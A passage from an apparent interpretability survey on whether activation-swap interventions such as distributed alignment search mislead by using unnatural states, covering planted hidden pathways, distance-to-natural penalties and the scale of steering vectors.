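*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how part of a state can have more effect than the whole. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In GPT-2, if the direction contributes 46.7% and the whole layer −8%, the rest must contribute about −55%. This arithmetic fits both explanations because it doesn't show whether the network ever uses the two parts separately.

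Tanyel and Ayvaz trace much of the excess to how researchers train the swap. The usual objective rewards a larger effect even after the edit has matched the effect of changing the whole input. On movie reviews in one small model, a learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of changing the whole input. When they changed only the objective, to match the whole-input effect instead, the learned effects came close to it across fourteen models.

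An edit can also mislead when the directions it uses are active on natural inputs. One of the spurious variables in *Parasite Features* imitates the carry in Llama-3.1-8B. Giving 27 + 64 the carry value of 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The learned map succeeded at such swaps by combining one direction that separates problems with and without a carry and another that moves the answer up or down by 10. But removing the plane that contains both directions lowered accuracy on ordinary addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so addition seems to depend on it very little. Since the model may use the second direction for other inputs, the edited state can be one that it reaches naturally from those inputs but not from the ones being edited.

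Distance from natural states is therefore a poor guide to whether an edit is misleading. In the copying network, the natural states lie on the line (t, 0, t). The misleading swap gives (3, 2, 1), about 2.4 from this line, while swapping the correct unit gives (1, 0, 5), about 2.8 away.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found the same pattern in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added hidden pathways that were inactive on every prompt in their benchmark, then switched them off to see which edits relied on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", the edits that succeeded only because of an added pathway tended to be *closer* to natural states than other successful edits.

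Training also favored the planted pathways. When at least some of a pathway's neurons left their natural range, 81–100% of the successful edits from distributed alignment search on this task relied mainly on that pathway. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%, depending on the model and the type of pathway.

A better test is to rerun the edit while holding later neurons within the ranges they have on natural inputs, and see how much of the effect disappears. This worked well for the same kinds of pathway, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

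The planted pathways don't show how common the problem is in ordinary models. In the same four models without them, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The main exception was a search deliberately kept away from the most obvious directions, where 49 of 154 successes on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B depended on such neurons. These rates could be too low, because the check detected at most 2.6% of successes through planted pathways that kept each neuron within its range.

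### Training edits to stay near natural states

Grant and colleagues propose to add a term to the objective used to train a swap. For each swap, the analyst finds natural inputs that already have the intended combination of values and averages their activations to get a target t. If ĥ is the edited state, the extra loss is

L = ½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½cos(ĥ, t)

The first part penalizes distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The total loss is the usual loss plus εL, where ε sets the weight of L.

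They first applied this to Boundless DAS on the 7-billion-parameter model. With small values of ε, the edited states moved closer to natural ones, and the swaps stayed as accurate as before or possibly became more accurate.

They then used artificial data with ten classes, defined by two features hidden among 16 dimensions of noise. They trained the swaps using only a version of the new loss, applied to the directions that represent the features, without checking the network's answers. The earth mover's distance along those features was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary training. Both methods were more than 99% accurate.

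The new loss also produced directions that worked better on unfamiliar classes. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on these classes was about 3.4 percentage points lower for every 0.1 increase in distance. The runs used three different objectives, so distance may not have caused the difference in accuracy.

The loss penalizes both harmless and harmful departures. Grant and colleagues warn that reducing distance doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. An average of natural states can also be a poor target. In the three-unit network, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates none of the units, so the network outputs B. The researchers avoided this problem in the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model by generating a matching input for each swap.

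Liu and Chen instead penalize unnatural activity in later layers. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, this reduced the share of successful edits that relied mainly on planted pathways from about 99% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't help much when they barred the search from the directions the model uses. The search then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its successes still relied on planted pathways.

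### The cost of staying natural

The loss proposed by Grant and colleagues needs a natural example of the combination of concept values the analyst wants. Suppose two concepts have the same value on every input, so every natural state has the form (t, t). To measure the effect of the first concept alone, an analyst has to change (0, 0) to (1, 0), but no input produces (1, 0). The natural state nearest to it is (0.5, 0.5), which changes both concepts. If the analyst allows only natural states, they cannot measure the two concepts' separate effects.

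By Woodward's criteria, we might then doubt that these are two variables, since nobody could set them independently. But the network may still process them separately, and an unnatural edit can reveal this. In the earlier example, the unnatural pair showed that only the coordinate's sign mattered, not its size.

When two concepts are correlated but sometimes occur apart, an intervention may be able to change one without the other and still produce a natural state, meaning one the network normally reaches. *MANCE* (2026) hypothesizes that, among edits with equal effects on the target concept, those that follow the natural states disturb other concepts less. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a way to make such edits. It moves activations along a curved surface fitted to natural states, rather than in a straight line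 by adding a vector. This avoids unnatural states between two natural ones, but it cannot produce a combination of concepts that is missing from the surface.

Steering may also be too weak to be useful if it is limited to changes of natural size. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) examined two combinations of model and task in which steering worked. The successful vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change in activations, and steering at the natural scale had little effect. Edits this large may be good enough for controlling a model, but their success is weak evidence that the model normally produces its answers in the same way.
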